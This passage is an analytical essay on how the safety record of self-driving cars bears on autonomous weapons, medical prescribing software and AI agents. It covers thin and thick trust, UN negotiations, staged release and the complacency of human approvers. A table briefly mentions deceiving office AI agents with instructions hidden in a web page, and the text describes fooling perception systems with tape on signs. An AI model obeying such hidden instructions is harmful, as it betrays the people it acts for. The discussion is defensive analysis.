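The comparison between autonomous weapons and cars is stronger than it was in 2018 because Waymo now has a safety record to support it. But that record comes from cars designed to avoid hitting people, whereas an autonomous weapon has to select which people or objects to hit.

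The philosopher Erich Riesen defends autonomous weapons without appealing to self-driving cars in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He argues that if a weapon obeyed the laws of war as reliably as the average system under human control, an army fighting a just war should use it, because doing so would spare the army's own soldiers death, guilt and trauma. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can wait to identify a target more clearly where a frightened soldier might shoot.

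Riesen answers the claim that machines lack moral judgement by arguing that people can make the judgements in advance, and that only evidence can show whether a machine will carry them out reliably. Cars provide some of that evidence. In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi carried out its engineers' judgement about side collisions, but the collision had been at the front. A weapon with good rules about surrender would have the same problem if it couldn't recognise someone surrendering.

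### Trust and deception

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) ask what it would take for soldiers to trust an autonomous weapon. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish "thin" trust from "thick" trust. Thin trust requires knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, while thick trust requires understanding why it acts, so that one can rely on it in new conditions. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in each other.

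A weapon that plans and adapts is too unpredictable for thin trust, and soldiers are unlikely to understand why it acts as it does well enough for thick trust. Greater autonomy may therefore reduce trust. Roff and Danks suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs, and training it alongside the unit that will use it. They also suggest changing how armies develop and buy such weapons so that everyone understands them.

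Robotaxi passengers need only thin trust, since the company keeps its cars on streets it has mapped and has results from hundreds of millions of miles. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that weapons could earn trust within similar limits. A weapon's reliability depends on where it is used and who uses it. Even a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert, and a marine who keeps it clean will get better results than a novice. The article also describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source. Their behavior is predictable, and so is the risk that one fired near a civilian transmitter will hit it.

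This is a good answer to anyone who calls all autonomous weapons unreliable. But it depends on commanders respecting the limits, and an army that is losing has strong reasons to ignore them. An enemy can also change the conditions.

Danks explains in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that a few pieces of tape can make some cars' software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Vandals seldom do this on the road, but an enemy in war would try very hard to find a similar trick. The ICRC lists deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

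A low average failure rate is weaker evidence that a system can be trusted when an enemy can deceive it. Suppose a system misreads one scene in 10,000. That may be an excellent record if scenes come up by chance, but an enemy who discovers which scene it misreads can reproduce that scene every day, and the system could fail in close to 100% of those attacks.

Danks warns that an enemy will try to press any off button on a weapon, so he prefers that a human decide before the mission begins whether to launch it. Driverless cars, by contrast, need a way to be stopped during a trip, since remote staff may have to intervene.

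### Cars in the UN talks

In its 2019 submission to the weapons talks, the ICRC pointed to civilian standards for self-driving cars and industrial robots when it urged states to limit autonomy in weapons. It noted that these standards require human supervision or fail-safe, predictable behaviour, and limits on where and how people use the machines. The ICRC added in the full report that even after billions of kilometres of simulated driving, it is unclear when a car has been tested enough.

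If society demands this much of a taxi, it seems odd to demand less of a weapon. But the submission also calls human supervision an absolute minimum for weapons, while driverless taxis now operate without anyone continuously watching each car. Requiring constant supervision of weapons therefore needs a justification specific to war, and enemy deception is a good one.

The factual claims in the American and ICRC papers are compatible, since a technology can save lives and still need limits. States still disagree about whether those limits should be legally binding. In November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not decide whether they would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the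 United States, Russia and Israel opposed one.

According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an attacker must tell civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Driving offers little evidence about whether machines can judge proportionality, because a car never has to decide how many bystanders' deaths a military objective is worth.

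Self-driving cars may affect public opinion about autonomous weapons. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) mentions commentators who think growing acceptance of autonomy in cars and health care could extend to weapons, though it calls the evidence mixed.

### Prescriptions and AI agents

In medicine, people have sometimes generalised too quickly from a machine's success. Cummings recalls that when IBM's Watson attracted attention about ten years before her article, people feared large job losses in medicine, and some AI experts wanted to stop training radiologists. Those fears had not come true by 2023. She thinks Watson was good at guessing but poor at deciding what to do with incomplete information.

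SAE's levels can help classify medical software by whether a doctor must check each decision. A program that proposes a treatment for a doctor to approve resembles driver assistance, while one that prescribes by itself within set limits is closer to a driverless taxi.

A clinic could reduce physician review in steps. Suppose it lets a program prescribe for acne, but only from a short list of creams. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the program's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

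The short list works like an operational design domain, and the approving physician works like the safety driver in a test car. The formula used earlier for road deaths shows how much each stage can establish. If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for a rash but would be far too high for a fatal bleed.

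AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing a company's files or making payments, raise the same problem of supervision. Suppose an agent asks an employee for approval 200 times a working day, and one request a month is dangerous. The employee has to spot one bad request in about 4,000. After weeks of harmless requests, the employee is in much the same position as the operator in Tempe, and may also approve something without understanding it, as Waymo's remote assistant did.

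### Which lessons transfer

The table compares driving with the other tasks on five points that affect how far evidence from cars applies to them.

| | Driving | Attacking targets | Diagnosing and prescribing | Office work by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How clear is the goal? | Mostly clear | Often disputed, especially how much civilian harm is acceptable | Fairly clear, though patients weigh side effects differently | Anything from exact to vague |
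| How quickly do errors show? | Crashes at once, near misses perhaps never | Perhaps never, if nobody finds out who died | Within minutes or after years | At once if a program won't run, much later if advice is bad |
| How many comparable trials exist? | Millions of miles a week | Few, and wars differ | Many for common illnesses, few for rare ones | Many for routine tasks |
| Is someone trying to deceive the system? | Rarely | Nearly always | Sometimes, for instance to obtain a drug | Sometimes, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page |
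| Is there a safe stop? | Often, but not on a fast road | Often, by not firing | Often, by calling a doctor, but not in an emergency | Often, but not halfway through a payment |

A good driving record is weakest as evidence for weapons, which differ from cars on each of the first four points. Some weapons have an advantage on the fifth. In the Carnegie Council podcast, Cummings says that "not firing is a safe state", and suggests software that diverts a weapon if it detects children near the target. If killing a civilian by mistake is 99 times as bad as missing a chance to hit a legitimate target, a weapon should fire only if its target is more than 99% likely to be legitimate. A car in traffic can't wait for that much certainty before every move. Holding fire is not a safe state in missile defence, because it may let the missile through.

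Staged release transfers well to medicine, where researchers can also test software in ways that are hard to arrange on the road. They can run it on old cases whose outcomes they know, or assign patients at random to the software or a doctor. But errors can take longer to appear, so each stage has to last long enough to reveal them. Suppose a physician approves each of the software's prescriptions for a clinic's first 100 patients. If the clinic sees those patients in two weeks and a side effect takes two months to develop, that stage will end before anyone notices the problem.

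Waymo's August 2025 update, which made a harmless courtesy rule dangerous, is one of the most useful precedents for AI agents. A company that replaces the model behind an agent could introduce a similar fault for every customer at once. It should therefore repeat its old safety tests after each change, including tests of parts nobody meant to alter.

The lessons about supervision apply to all four tasks because they concern people more than cars. An employee who approves an AI agent's payments can grow as complacent as a safety driver. The lessons about perception apply to fewer of them. The problem of tape on a stop sign is relevant to a drone that identifies targets by camera, but it has little bearing on a program that chooses acne cream from a patient's written answers.
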